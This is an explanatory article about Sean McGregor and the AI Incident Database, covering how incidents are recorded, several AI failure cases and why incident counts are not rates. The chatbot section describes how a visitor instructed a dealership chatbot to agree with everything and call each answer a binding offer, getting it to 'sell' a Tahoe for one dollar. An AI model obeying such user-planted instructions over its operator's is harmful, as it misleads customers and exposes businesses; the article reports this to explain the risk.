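# Sean McGregor's interviews and press commentary on AI failures and incident tracking

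## Who Sean McGregor is and what the AI Incident Database records

Sean McGregor is a machine learning researcher who founded the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, real-world harm. He began the collection in 2018 and opened it to the public in November 2020. Each entry is an AI incident with one or more incident reports attached, which are articles or documents about the event, mostly from the press. Since then McGregor has explained the project to magazines, podcasts and government workshops, and his argument has stayed much the same: people who build AI systems repeat each other's mistakes because they have no shared record of them. How well the database supports that argument depends on which events it includes and who selects them.

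### From wildfire research to AI audits

McGregor took his doctorate at Oregon State University, where he used reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns a policy by trial and error, to study when managers should put out fires on public land. A fire today changes what can burn decades later, so he built a simulator that followed vegetation and fire over a hundred years. The best policy depended on how much people valued timber, clean air or a healthy forest, and his final product was an interface that let users change those values. Giving smoky days zero weight, for instance, often changed the resulting policy.

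In Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor* (late 2025), McGregor recalled that people who heard about this research would tell him how they planned to use it, and that their plans often did not fit the "spaghetti code" underneath. He dreaded hearing that a land manager had followed his software and charred a landscape. In Practical AI's *AI incidents, audits, and the limits of benchmarks* (2026), he again worried that a forester might not realise the simulation was research code and might set aside their own knowledge of good and bad fires.

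His later jobs mostly concern that handover from the people who build a system to the people who rely on it. After an internship fell through on its first morning, he turned to consulting, including as technical lead for the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a competition for AI projects. He then worked at Syntiant, which makes low-power chips that run neural networks inside hearing aids and other consumer devices. After that he started a company to test machine learning systems. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety organisation founded in 1894, bought the company's intellectual property, and McGregor then started the Digital Safety Research Institute at the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. He left in March 2025.

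According to the biography on MIT's *Sean McGregor* page, McGregor is executive director of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit behind the database, and co-founder and lead research engineer of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on third-party audits of AI developers' claims. He also leads a workstream at MLCommons, an industry body that builds benchmarks, and is a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

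His position at the database itself looks contradictory at first. On the About page of the AI Incident Database he appears among the emeritus board members, who hold no governance position, and the journalist Bob Sullivan called him only "one of its leaders" in a June 2026 post, *Artificial Intelligence needs a police blotter. Wait, it already has one!* But the same About page also names him as executive director, and he used that title on his slides for a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in May 2026. He runs the organisation, in other words, without a vote on its board. (The About page has at least one stale line: he still appears there as a director of the UL institute he left in 2025.)

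### The spreadsheet and the launch

In 2018, members of the Partnership on AI, an organisation funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups, were discussing a taxonomy of AI failures but had no collection of failures to classify. McGregor, who represented the XPRIZE Foundation there, told The Next Web in *A closer look at the AI Incident Database of machine learning failures* (2021) that he knew of aviation's accident databases and committed during a meeting to building the equivalent for AI.

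McGregor started with a spreadsheet. Catherine Olsson, formerly of Google Brain, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who were among those already keeping informal lists, gave him their material. McGregor (2021) explained in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that readers had to page through links in those lists to find anything relevant, and that each list reflected one person's view of what had gone wrong. His database offered full-text search, gave every incident a number that other people could cite, and put competing accounts of an event side by side. Incident 3, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, had 18 reports, partly because people disagreed about how much the technology or the humans were to blame.

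The Partnership on AI introduced the database on 18 November 2020 in a post by McGregor, *When AI Systems Fail*, which addressed product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. McGregor (2021) reported in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that tens of thousands of people from 157 countries had visited the database by July 2021, when the first complete taxonomy went live.

### Why "incident"

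McGregor discussed the rejected alternatives to "incident" in his NIST talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). "Accident", "failure" and "malfunction" exclude intentional harm. "Vulnerability", "threat" and "hazard" describe a standing weakness or danger, and he wanted a word for something that happened; on his slide, he called them "not event-y". He found "misuse", "crash", "recall" and "catastrophe" too specific. He preferred "incident" because, as he told Practical AI, it is "sufficiently vague while still meaning something".

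The word "incident" comes from aviation, where an accident involves substantial damage or death and an incident only raises the risk of one, as when a crew puts out a cockpit fire before it burns anybody. McGregor used "incident" for both. His 2021 paper defined an AI incident as a situation in which AI systems "caused, or very nearly ...". The current guidelines use a more careful working definition, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, gives as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated.

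The words "alleged" and "implicated" matter because the editors work mainly from published accounts and can seldom examine the system itself. An entry therefore records a credible claim, not a finding of fault. Near harm also counts, so self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights became Incident 8. If the harm has yet to occur or come to light, the editors file an "issue" instead. They also define "AI" broadly enough to include the flight control software in the Boeing case, which followed fixed rules and did not learn from data.

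McGregor gave this account of the word in 2026, but the launch material differs a little. It is mostly about failures, starting with the title of the Partnership's post, and its worked examples are products that went wrong. Still, the word was broad enough to cover fraud and other misuse when those cases arrived in large numbers. Its breadth also means that an engineer learns very little from the term "AI incident" alone. McGregor seems to agree, since he closed the NIST talk by asking people to specify their incident types and to separate attacks on AI systems from misuse and from unintended harm.

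### From news story to database record

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes, had falsely recorded that a patient took illegal drugs. By late September the AI Incident Database listed the story on its homepage as Incident 1695. Its published rules describe how such an article gets into the database.

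Anyone can submit a link to the database through a web form, which checks it against existing reports and records the title, source, author and dates. Daniel Atherton, the lead editor, does much of the searching. He has contributed 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor. In spring 2026 he was searching Balkan and other southeastern European news outlets for events that the database had missed (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

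A human editor then reviews the submission. The AI Incident Database's editors' guide includes a 60-second check with three questions: does the article describe a specific event, would the harm have happened without the AI, and is it more than ordinary friction? The scribe story passes easily, since it concerns a particular appointment, the software made up the claim, and a false drug history in a medical file can keep affecting the patient. Other submissions take longer, and McGregor has described the first 6,173 reports as 6,173 debates.

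Next the editor decides whether the event is already in the database. This one was new, so it received its own incident number, and the ABC article was filed under it as report 7975. Another outlet's article or a lawsuit by the patient would go under the same incident, because the guide warns editors not to mistake a later article, lawsuit or correction for a new event.

If the same scribe invented a drug habit for another patient, that would be a "variant", which Paeth and colleagues define as an event with the same causes, similar harm and the same AI system as a known incident. The category exists because popular products can repeat an error on an enormous scale. McGregor told Practical AI that some small harms may recur millions of times a day, and that by admitting them all the editors might be "lassoing an infinity". The editors lean towards events that could help somebody build a safer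 system. This is a sensible rule for collecting lessons, but it means the database was never meant to count every harm.

Some cases don't fit the scheme. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm helped the authorities wrongly accuse families of fraud, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues point out that an editor could count this as one incident or as one for every family, and that nobody can say exactly when it began or ended. How editors count such cases greatly affects any total.

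The last step is classification, which is done by both people and software. The founding design let outside organisations apply their own taxonomies without having to agree with one another. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contributed one that sorts incidents by type of harm, and another covers technical causes. Both need trained people, which limits how many incidents they cover. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the harm taxonomy covered 214 incidents and the technical one 188, out of more than 750. Software classifies more incidents. The tracker behind MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* runs a language model over the incident reports and rates each incident in 13 categories of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Its makers estimate that the model agrees with expert consensus about as closely as two human experts agree with each other, and they advise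 readers to treat the resulting trends as indicative.

### How large the database is

The database launched with 77 incidents and 1,174 articles, or reports, according to figures McGregor gave The Batch for *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong*. The Next Web soon confused the two counts, crediting the project in January 2021 with more than 1,000 incidents when it had more than 1,000 reports. WIRED used the right unit in June 2021, when it reported 100 incidents. The 2025 paper by Paeth and colleagues gave totals of more than 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports. McGregor spoke of more than 1,000 incidents and 5,000 reports in February 2026, and gave a count of 6,173 reports in his NIST talk that May.

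The average number of reports per incident has dropped from about 15 at launch to four or five. A likely explanation is that the people who kept the early lists collected famous cases, which the press had covered heavily, while the editors now add many events that only one or two outlets reported.

The May figure is the most recent published count. In late September 2026, the newest entry on the homepage, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was Incident 1697, and the newest report was number 7977. Those numbers are identifiers, not totals. The editors added 109 incident numbers from February to April 2026 and, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026, 148 from May to July. The rate of additions doesn't measure how often harm occurs, because part of the editors' work is catching up on older incidents. One of the September additions concerns a Kansas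 police lieutenant whose arrest made the local news in 2022.

### What interviewers have asked him

The first journalists to cover the database wanted to know what was in it and whom it would embarrass. McGregor said in Vice's *This Database Is Finally Holding AI Accountable* that he hoped to inspire companies rather than shame them. He thought a company was most accountable when a mistake happened a second time, because it could have learned from the first. WIRED's 2021 article took a harsher tone, presenting the database as an AI "Hall of Shame".

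By late 2025 interviewers' questions had become more technical and more about institutions. The host of Into AI Safety asked first what was broken about how the field measures AI systems, then about liability and who should pay auditors. That December the lawyer Andrew Burt began a video series with McGregor, introduced in *Inside the Incident Episode 1* (2025). The series examines one case at a time for people who manage AI risk inside companies. Practical AI's hosts asked how he finds out about failures that companies keep secret, and how an audit differs from a benchmark. Some of this change surely reflects his move into auditing.

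The audience changed again in May 2026, when Sullivan interviewed him for *Scammers Use AI to Make Lost Pet Scams More Believable*, a fraud podcast episode from AARP, an American organisation for older people. Sullivan asked a consumer's questions, including how hard it is to fake a photograph of somebody's injured dog and whether the work had changed how McGregor behaved with his own family. McGregor said he had told the people in his life that he would never urgently need their money, and that they should hang up on any caller who used his voice to ask for it. He also described a change in AI that helps explain the new questions. AI systems are unsafe at first because they are unreliable, he said, and as they improve they become reliable for criminals too.

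## Malfunctions in cars, cameras, chatbots and decision systems

McGregor attributes this early unreliability to the way developers build AI systems. For a machine learning system, they collect examples, such as photographs of number plates with the correct readings, and an algorithm adjusts the system until its answers match. Nobody writes out what it should do in every case. Tests on further examples show how often the system errs, but only on inputs similar to those collected. McGregor told AARP that AI isn't always robust "to all the ways in which the world varies". He expects a system to become safer as it is used, because unexpected cases supply data that the original examples lacked.

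On Practical AI he described the same problem from the developers' side, saying that they release a product and then discover a situation nobody on the team had imagined. Adding examples can fix a gap in the data, but a gap in the designers' thinking may need a rule, an extra check or a decision not to use the system in that situation.

### Cameras

One of McGregor's favourite incidents involves a traffic fine. In 2021 David and Paula Knight, of Dorking in Surrey, received a penalty notice for driving in a bus lane in Bath on 29 July. They hadn't been in the city that day. According to ITV News' *Couple fined for driving in Bath bus lane* (2021), the council's photographs showed a woman walking in the lane in a T-shirt marked "KNITTER". The Knights' van had the personalised plate KN19 TER. According to The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian's Shirt Is a License Plate*,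 the strap of the woman's bag partly covered the lettering.

Five of the seven characters on the shirt match the plate exactly. A capital I looks much like a 1, and the strap probably altered the first T enough for it to pass as a 9. British plates of this type have digits in the third and fourth positions, so software that assumes it is reading a plate has a reason to prefer digits there. The damage was done by that assumption, and McGregor doubts that the camera's makers had ever thought about a pedestrian in a printed shirt. The case is indeed the AI Incident Database's *Incident 171*, where the possible technical causes include a misidentified context, a badly set threshold and a failure to generalise. (The entry's one-line description wrongly says that the council fined the woman in the shirt.)

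*Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman’s top* (Shah, 2021) reports that Paula Knight concluded "no one had looked at the picture". Anybody who checked the photograph could have stopped the letter. The fine had already risen from £60 to £90 when the couple contacted the council, whose staff burst out laughing and waived it. McGregor tells the story to show how hard the world is, but the council also sent out a machine's reading without checking it.

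In November 2018, a camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo mistook a face in an advertisement on the side of a bus for a jaywalker. The face belonged to Dong Mingzhu, who chaired the air-conditioner maker Gree Electric, and it appeared on a large street screen where police displayed the faces of jaywalkers. The AI Incident Database has 24 reports of this under *Incident 36* and classifies it as a robustness failure, meaning that something in the system's surroundings or inputs made it go wrong. The software recognised the face correctly but had no effective test of whether it belonged to a living person at the crossing. City buses commonly carry pictures of faces, so the designers could have foreseen this error. The police deleted the offence and said they had upgraded the technology.

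Plate readers also misread real plates. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in Sherwood, Arkansas, where a camera misread an SUV's plate and officers held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back. The camera was reading the kind of input it was built for, and when cameras read enormous numbers of plates, even a low error rate will produce some false alarms. McGregor's example of the knitter is memorable because it is so unlikely, which also makes it a poor guide to how most misreadings happen.

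### Cars

As an example for physical systems, McGregor described seeing a dog jump out of a car in stop-and-go traffic. The drivers around it stopped until its owner had fetched it. He told AARP that nobody really knows what an autonomous car would do, because such cars have encountered few dogs in the middle of a freeway and are built to keep moving. No AI system was involved in the event, so his comparison is a thought experiment.

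After its cars entered construction zones in May 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. One passenger wrote that his car had gone through cones, swerved around trucks and sped away from police. SFist (2026) reported that a second video from him showed a remote operator taking over before this began. Waymo updated its software and resumed freeway service in late July.

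According to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from every freeway in the state. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but city rides continued. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (MyNewsLA.com, 2026) reported that the restriction will stay until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

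The highway patrol incident fits McGregor's account well. Police rarely slow all the traffic on a freeway by driving in front of it. Human drivers understand that they should stay behind, as they did for the dog, but the Waymo car tried to proceed. Freeway closures also vary from night to night, and Waymo had offered freeway trips in Los Angeles only since November 2025.

The construction zones fit McGregor's explanation less well. Waymo told SFist that its cars safely pass through such zones more than 10,000 times a day, so the hazard was familiar, although that figure doesn't separate freeways from city streets. In June, Waymo filed a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for a car entering a zone at speed: it failed to recognise the zone "and/or"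 it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Failure to recognise a closure is the kind of gap that McGregor describes. But if a car detects the closure and drives in because it wrongly prioritises avoiding other hazards, training it on more pictures of cones won't necessarily fix the problem.

The repetition is even harder to explain on McGregor's account. Waymo had the operational history, had diagnosed the defect and had changed the software, yet its cars entered another closure just over three months after service resumed. McGregor holds companies most accountable for repeated mistakes, so by his standard November was worse than May. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated" and has pointed to its low crash rate per mile. The update may well have made incursions rarer, even though a few still happened. The DMV evidently judged that reducing them wasn't enough where people are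 working on foot.

### Chatbots

In December 2023, the website chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a visitor a Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. The visitor had first instructed the bot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. The dealership did not sell him the car.

The chatbot ran on ChatGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Such a model receives the business's instructions and the customer's messages as one continuous text and can't reliably determine which should take priority, so it was fairly normal for the chatbot to agree. A human salesman would have known that no dealer sells a new car for a dollar, whatever the customer asked him to say.

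Burt and McGregor opened their video series, *Inside the Incident*, with this case, to examine its cause, its legal implications and its lessons for AI governance. The customer's trick weakens their legal position. Courts are generally reluctant to hold a seller to an obvious mistake that the buyer knew about, and this buyer had told the chatbot what to say. Someone who asked an honest question and relied on a plausible but wrong price would have a much better claim. A dealer can let a chatbot describe cars while ordinary software or a salesperson sets the price, so that nothing a customer types can change it.

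McGregor's remarks on Practical AI about general-purpose models help to explain how a dealer ends up with such a bot. Safety engineers normally start from a known context and ask what could go wrong in it. A model that people can use for anything has no such context, which McGregor said "broke the safety frame". He said that a college would have to pilot a model for remedial maths before believing that it suited its students, because the developer probably hadn't tested it in those circumstances. The same difficulty arises when a dealer in Watsonville uses a general-purpose model to sell cars.

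The bag strap was a chance occurrence, but the Tahoe customer deliberately looked for words that would make the bot misbehave. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) treats such manipulation as an attack on an AI system and notes that it remains effective even against models that have had extensive safety testing. Developers can add each known trick to the training data, but people will keep trying new ones.

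### Decision systems

The shirt and the dog are McGregor's own examples. The bias cases below come from the database and Hoffmann's review, so applying McGregor's account to them tests it rather than summarizing his views.

In June 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts users' pictures, labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. The case is Incident 16 and has 23 reports. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. A common explanation, which resembles McGregor's account, is that the training photographs included too few dark-skinned people. But the developers could have foreseen that users would have photographs of Black people. If the explanation is right, the app encountered pictures outside its sample because the developers had chosen the sample badly.

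Face recognition led to more serious harm when police acted on it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry still of a shoplifter. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents in the database in which faulty face recognition led to a wrongful arrest. Even good software can produce many false matches in a large search. If it wrongly matches one photograph in 100,000, police who search ten million should expect about 100 false matches, and the culprit may not be in the collection at all. A match can therefore only be a lead, which somebody must check against other evidence. In the Williams case, a security contractor picked him out of a set of photographs, but this added very little to the software's match because she had only watched the surveillance video and hadn't seen the theft.

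In both cases, software misjudged pictures of Black people. Google could end that particular insult by removing a label centrally, but the arrests depended on many police forces, each with its own checking habits, and the error recurred.

Other decision systems fail in ways that have little to do with unfamiliar inputs. A 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which Hoffmann describes, reported that COMPAS, a program US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both statements can be true when recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups, so the dispute is partly about which kind of fairness a court should want, which a larger sample of the same records wouldn't settle. In Arkansas, an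 algorithm that allocated hours of home care to disabled people mishandled diabetes and cerebral palsy, which were major conditions in the population it served. It produced wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries.

Hoffmann groups the ways harm occurs into six mechanisms, which she drew from more than 200 incidents in the database. The table adds the number-plate and Tahoe cases to her examples.

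| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Hateful imitations of celebrities' voices |
| Attack on an AI system | Somebody manipulates the system's behaviour | The one-dollar Tahoe |
| AI failure | The system errs, degrades or gives biased results | The Bath number plate |
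| Failure of human oversight | People supervising the system miss or accept its errors | Cancelled UK visas |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in its setting | A Starbucks scheduling tool that gave staff erratic hours |

Hoffmann then checked the scheme on 200 randomly chosen incidents and linked 89 of them to AI failure, more than to any other mechanism. This supports McGregor's emphasis on systems that can't yet do their jobs reliably. But Hoffmann's AI failure category also covers bias and programming errors, and even if all 89 incidents involved unfamiliar inputs, they would make up fewer than half of the sample. She also warns that press coverage may underrepresent less visible mechanisms such as integration harm.

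### Do the usual remedies work?

In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported McGregor's advice on preventing such harm. In the passage that the Berkman Klein Center quotes, he says that people "should remain in the loop somewhere", meaning that a person should supervise or approve what an AI system does. The next sentence, which does not name him but probably reflects the same interview, adds that better guardrails and more careful training datasets can help.

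A human check would have spared the Knights their fine, but in Hoffmann's visa case people checked the machine's output and approved it anyway. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take an English test that the UK accepted for visas. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, and nobody seems to have asked whether nearly every candidate could have cheated. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, and the reviewers invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations. Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

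Some people supervising automated systems see the problem but can't act freely. Doctors in many US states must consult NarxCare, a program that gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse, before they prescribe controlled drugs. Doctors may formally overrule the score, but police in some states can inspect the data without a warrant, and doctors who fear for their licences have withheld medicine from patients who needed it. Drivers of partly automated cars lack time to react. NHTSA found many crashes in which the system handed control back less than a second before impact.

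From fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, Passi and Singh (2026) conclude in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a supervisor needs to understand the system, see what it is doing, have real control over it and be able to intervene in time. A clerk in Bath with the photograph on screen would have met all four conditions, but the doctors lacked control and the drivers lacked time. Passi and Singh add that a very reliable system can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting errors. The Waymo case, which involved a remote operator, shows that human involvement doesn't guarantee a good outcome, though the passenger's video isn't enough to tell whether the operator, the software or the handover was at fault.

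Speakers at US National Academies workshops had similar doubts. In TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say*, Alexandra Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that the human in the loop could become a "fig leaf" that prevents accountability for how companies design their tools. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure others caused. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research urged the field to measure how people and AI interact, even if the measurements are imperfect.

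None of this refutes McGregor, who makes only the modest claim that a person should be involved "somewhere". He also knows that oversight can fail, since he once worried about a forester who trusts research code over his own judgement. But his advice doesn't specify where in the process the person should be involved or what that person needs, and those details decided the outcome in the visa and NarxCare cases.

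Guardrails can also block legitimate uses. Hoffmann explains that a model can't detect a user's intentions, so a filter that blocks fraudulent emails will probably block some innocent ones too. Google's removal of the gorilla label stopped the app from insulting people with the word, but also from labelling gorillas. Limits on where a system operates or what it can do, such as the California freeway ban or denying a chatbot power over prices, tend to be more robust because they don't require the system to recognise its own mistakes. They also fit McGregor's account best, since they restore the known context that safety engineers need.

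Better training data could plausibly have helped Google Photos, and might keep a number-plate reader from mistaking shirts for plates. It would do little for a car programmed with the wrong priorities or for the faulty formula in Arkansas. Despite continuing complaints, neither the state agency nor the software's vendor found that formula's errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the program. Hoffmann therefore recommends that organisations using AI provide a complaints procedure with human review, so that people who can't afford to sue can still get a wrong decision corrected.

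## Deepfake fraud and what incident counts can show about its growth

Archer, an 11-year-old beagle mix, escaped from a garden in Deltona, Florida, on a Saturday night in April 2026. His owners, Bill and Allison Cosens, searched for more than two hours and posted his picture on local lost-dog pages. The next day a caller said that a car had hit Archer and that he might stay partly paralysed without emergency surgery costing $2,746. Allison asked for a photograph. About 30 seconds later she received one showing Archer's face, a wound on his shoulder, tubes in his mouth and two masked vets standing over him.

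Bill told AARP's podcast *The Perfect Scam* that he was ready to pay. Allison thought the picture looked slightly wrong, and she couldn't see why a vet would accept Zelle, a service for sending money between bank accounts. She said she would call back. The couple looked up the clinic's address and found that it was City Hall's. They also called county animal control, which had no injured dog. Their children then studied the photograph. It showed fur on Archer's belly, where he has bare skin, and the writing in the background was gibberish. A second picture, supposedly taken after the operation, included an x-ray dated December 2022. The family paid nothing, and Archer came home a few days later. The AI Incident Database now lists the case as *Incident 1478*.

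### Reliable enough for criminals

On the podcast, McGregor said that AI becomes reliable for criminals as it improves, which he called the "dual use problem". A dual-use technology serves good and bad purposes equally well. The worry then shifts from the system not working to the possibility that "it's working for the wrong people".

McGregor's best example is voice imitation. In an older scam, a caller pretended to be somebody's grandson in a Mexican jail and made the line noisy to hide the wrong voice. Criminals can now imitate the grandson's voice, or the voice of a chief executive telling an employee to transfer company money.

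Archer's picture fits this account only partly, because the software was still making mistakes, such as the furry belly and the gibberish. Those mistakes hardly mattered while Allison was looking at what seemed to be her injured dog. Criminals can profit from a technology well before it is right almost all the time, as a car's software has to be, because a scammer's picture only has to convince a few people for a few minutes.

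Low cost helps scammers do this. McGregor distinguishes deepfakes from "cheap fakes", which people make with ordinary tools such as Photoshop. A skilled editor could have put Archer on an operating table years ago, but the work took time, and most scams fail. As an invented example, if a hand-edited picture costs a scammer $20 in labour and a generated one costs 10 cents, then at $2,746 per victim the scammer breaks even when one in 137 attempts succeeds with edited pictures, or one in about 27,000 with generated ones. Somebody still had to talk to the Cosens family on the phone, but McGregor expects AI to deal with people more directly as well. He compared the result to the automated attacks that infect an outdated computer soon after it goes online, though people haven't become hardened against such attacks over the years as computers have.

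McGregor advises people to seek "unfakeable ground truth", meaning evidence that a computer can't currently produce. They can visit a physical place, contact an organisation through a channel they already trust, or ask themselves whether they could find the caller and knock on the door. The family's checks on the address and with animal control relied on this kind of evidence, and would have worked even if the photograph had been perfect. McGregor also suggested sending a lost dog's picture to shelters instead of posting it publicly, though he admitted this conflicts with wanting everybody to look out for the dog.

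### What the press reported

McGregor said the fake-dog scam was moving from a proof of concept to large-scale use. The database links Archer's case to a similar one from January 2026 in St. Petersburg, Florida. Two cases show that criminals have repeated the method, but not that it is common.

The Guardian made a broader claim in February 2026, under the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". The "study" was a blog post that Atherton, the database's lead editor, had published four days earlier to round up new entries. In it he called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" and deepfakes the front end of "an industrial fraud stack". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026), which McGregor co-wrote, later cited the headline as a sign of how much the public wants such declarations, and of the responsibility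 to get them right.

Atherton's evidence supports part of the claim. Among 108 new incident numbers, he pointed to 15 scams, from Thailand to Guernsey, most of which used a familiar face to sell an investment. The format is evidently standard and international. But the batch can't show a rate of growth, because it includes older events, one of them from 2020. Each entry also adds one to the count, whatever its size. One covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor, and another covers a Florida couple who lost $45,000.

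In January, TIME had published *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, in which Booth (2026) wrote that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 total had passed the 2024 total by October. Reports of malicious use had grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video had outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, face recognition and content moderation combined. Booth quoted Atherton and Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, but not McGregor. Atherton told Booth that the increase partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

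McGregor's account predicts this shift towards misuse. The shift would also appear if journalists had lost interest in misread number plates and become more interested in deepfakes, and the database alone isn't enough to rule that out.

### Why a count is not a rate

McGregor told Practical AI that "we can prove existence" but that assigning a rate to incidents is very difficult. He values journalism, the source of most entries, because reporters work hard to check the basic facts. For the same reason, he thinks it is harmful that journalists are less able to earn a living.

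Even careful readers can't always establish from press reports what happened. One of the two news reports attached to Archer's entry puts his disappearance in March, while the database dates the incident to 12 April. Accounts of the St. Petersburg case differ on whether anybody lost money. FOX 13 News' *Florida family warns of AI scam targeting owners of missing pets* reports that the victim's bank flagged the payment before the money moved, while Caplin News' *Scammers use AI photo of missing dog* reports that the couple lost $1,900.

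Many other cases never reach a journalist. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor also co-wrote, describes how cases are filtered out before they enter a database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and report it, and the report then has to reach the database and be accepted. A grandmother who never learns that a machine produced her grandson's voice, for example, can't report an AI incident. Dramatic events with vocal, English-speaking victims are the most likely to get through.

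News interest also fades. Archer's story was new and ended happily, but few news editors will want similar stories once they are common, so recorded cases could fall while the fraud spreads. A more thorough search by the incident database's editors raises the count even if the fraud isn't spreading.

Small harms that popular systems cause to very many people are mostly missing too. McGregor gave the example of a system that makes a billion people slightly more depressed. He said some of them would probably die as a result, but there would be no single event to report. In his slides for NIST, he applied the same idea to misuse, under the heading "We are approaching an infinity".

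The number of recorded incidents is the harm per use multiplied by the number of uses (the exposure) and by the share of cases that get recorded. Dividing the count by exposure leaves the other two factors. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, published by Tech Policy Press, an adviser to one of McGregor's projects calls the missing exposure figure the most important unsolved measurement challenge in the field.

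In a hypothetical case, a database records 100 incidents with an AI product in one year and 150 in the next, while uses of the product rise from one million to three million. The count has risen by half, but the recorded rate has halved, from 100 to 50 per million uses.

The true rate may have done something else. Suppose the database caught 10% of cases in the first year, so that there were really 1,000 cases per million uses. The second year then depends on the share it caught:

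| Share recorded in second year | Actual cases | Cases per million uses | Change in true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 750 | 250 | Falls by three quarters |
| 10% | 1,500 | 500 | Halves |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1,000 | None |
| 2.5% | 6,000 | 2,000 | Doubles |

The same 150 reported incidents could come from a product that had become four times safer or twice as dangerous, depending on how the share of incidents that get reported had changed. If that share stays constant, it cancels out when two periods are compared, and the trend is correct even though nobody knows the share. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this in their comparison. Fading news interest lowers the share, so it is a serious problem for any such comparison that depends on press reports.

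### Cars, where the exposure is known

Driverless cars are the easiest case, because companies have to report certain crashes and some of them announce their mileage. Waymo announced that its cars had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. If its crash rate per mile had stayed the same, its total number of crashes would also have doubled between those dates, so only a larger increase would mean the cars had become more dangerous.

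Mengesha and colleagues, who cite those announcements, calculated an incident rate for all US driverless cars. In federal records, they counted 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The rate doesn't cover dangerous driving that causes no injury or damage, such as entering a closed lane without hitting anything.

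The 2025 mileage is the weak point because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated it from Waymo's announcements and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Either estimate alone would give a 2025 rate of roughly 4.4 or 7.5, both below the 2024 figure. It is therefore fairly clear that the rate per mile improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Borrowing from public health

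McGregor presented both papers at NIST in May 2026 as attempts to measure harm better. Abraham and colleagues took their approach from disease surveillance, where officials have to act on late and incomplete case numbers. They place each type of incident in one of six phases rather than trying to calculate an exact rate. The phases are no evidenced occurrence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. "Endemic" means the harm persists at a steady level. To choose a phase, they adjust incident counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention where they have the data, and then look for lasting changes.

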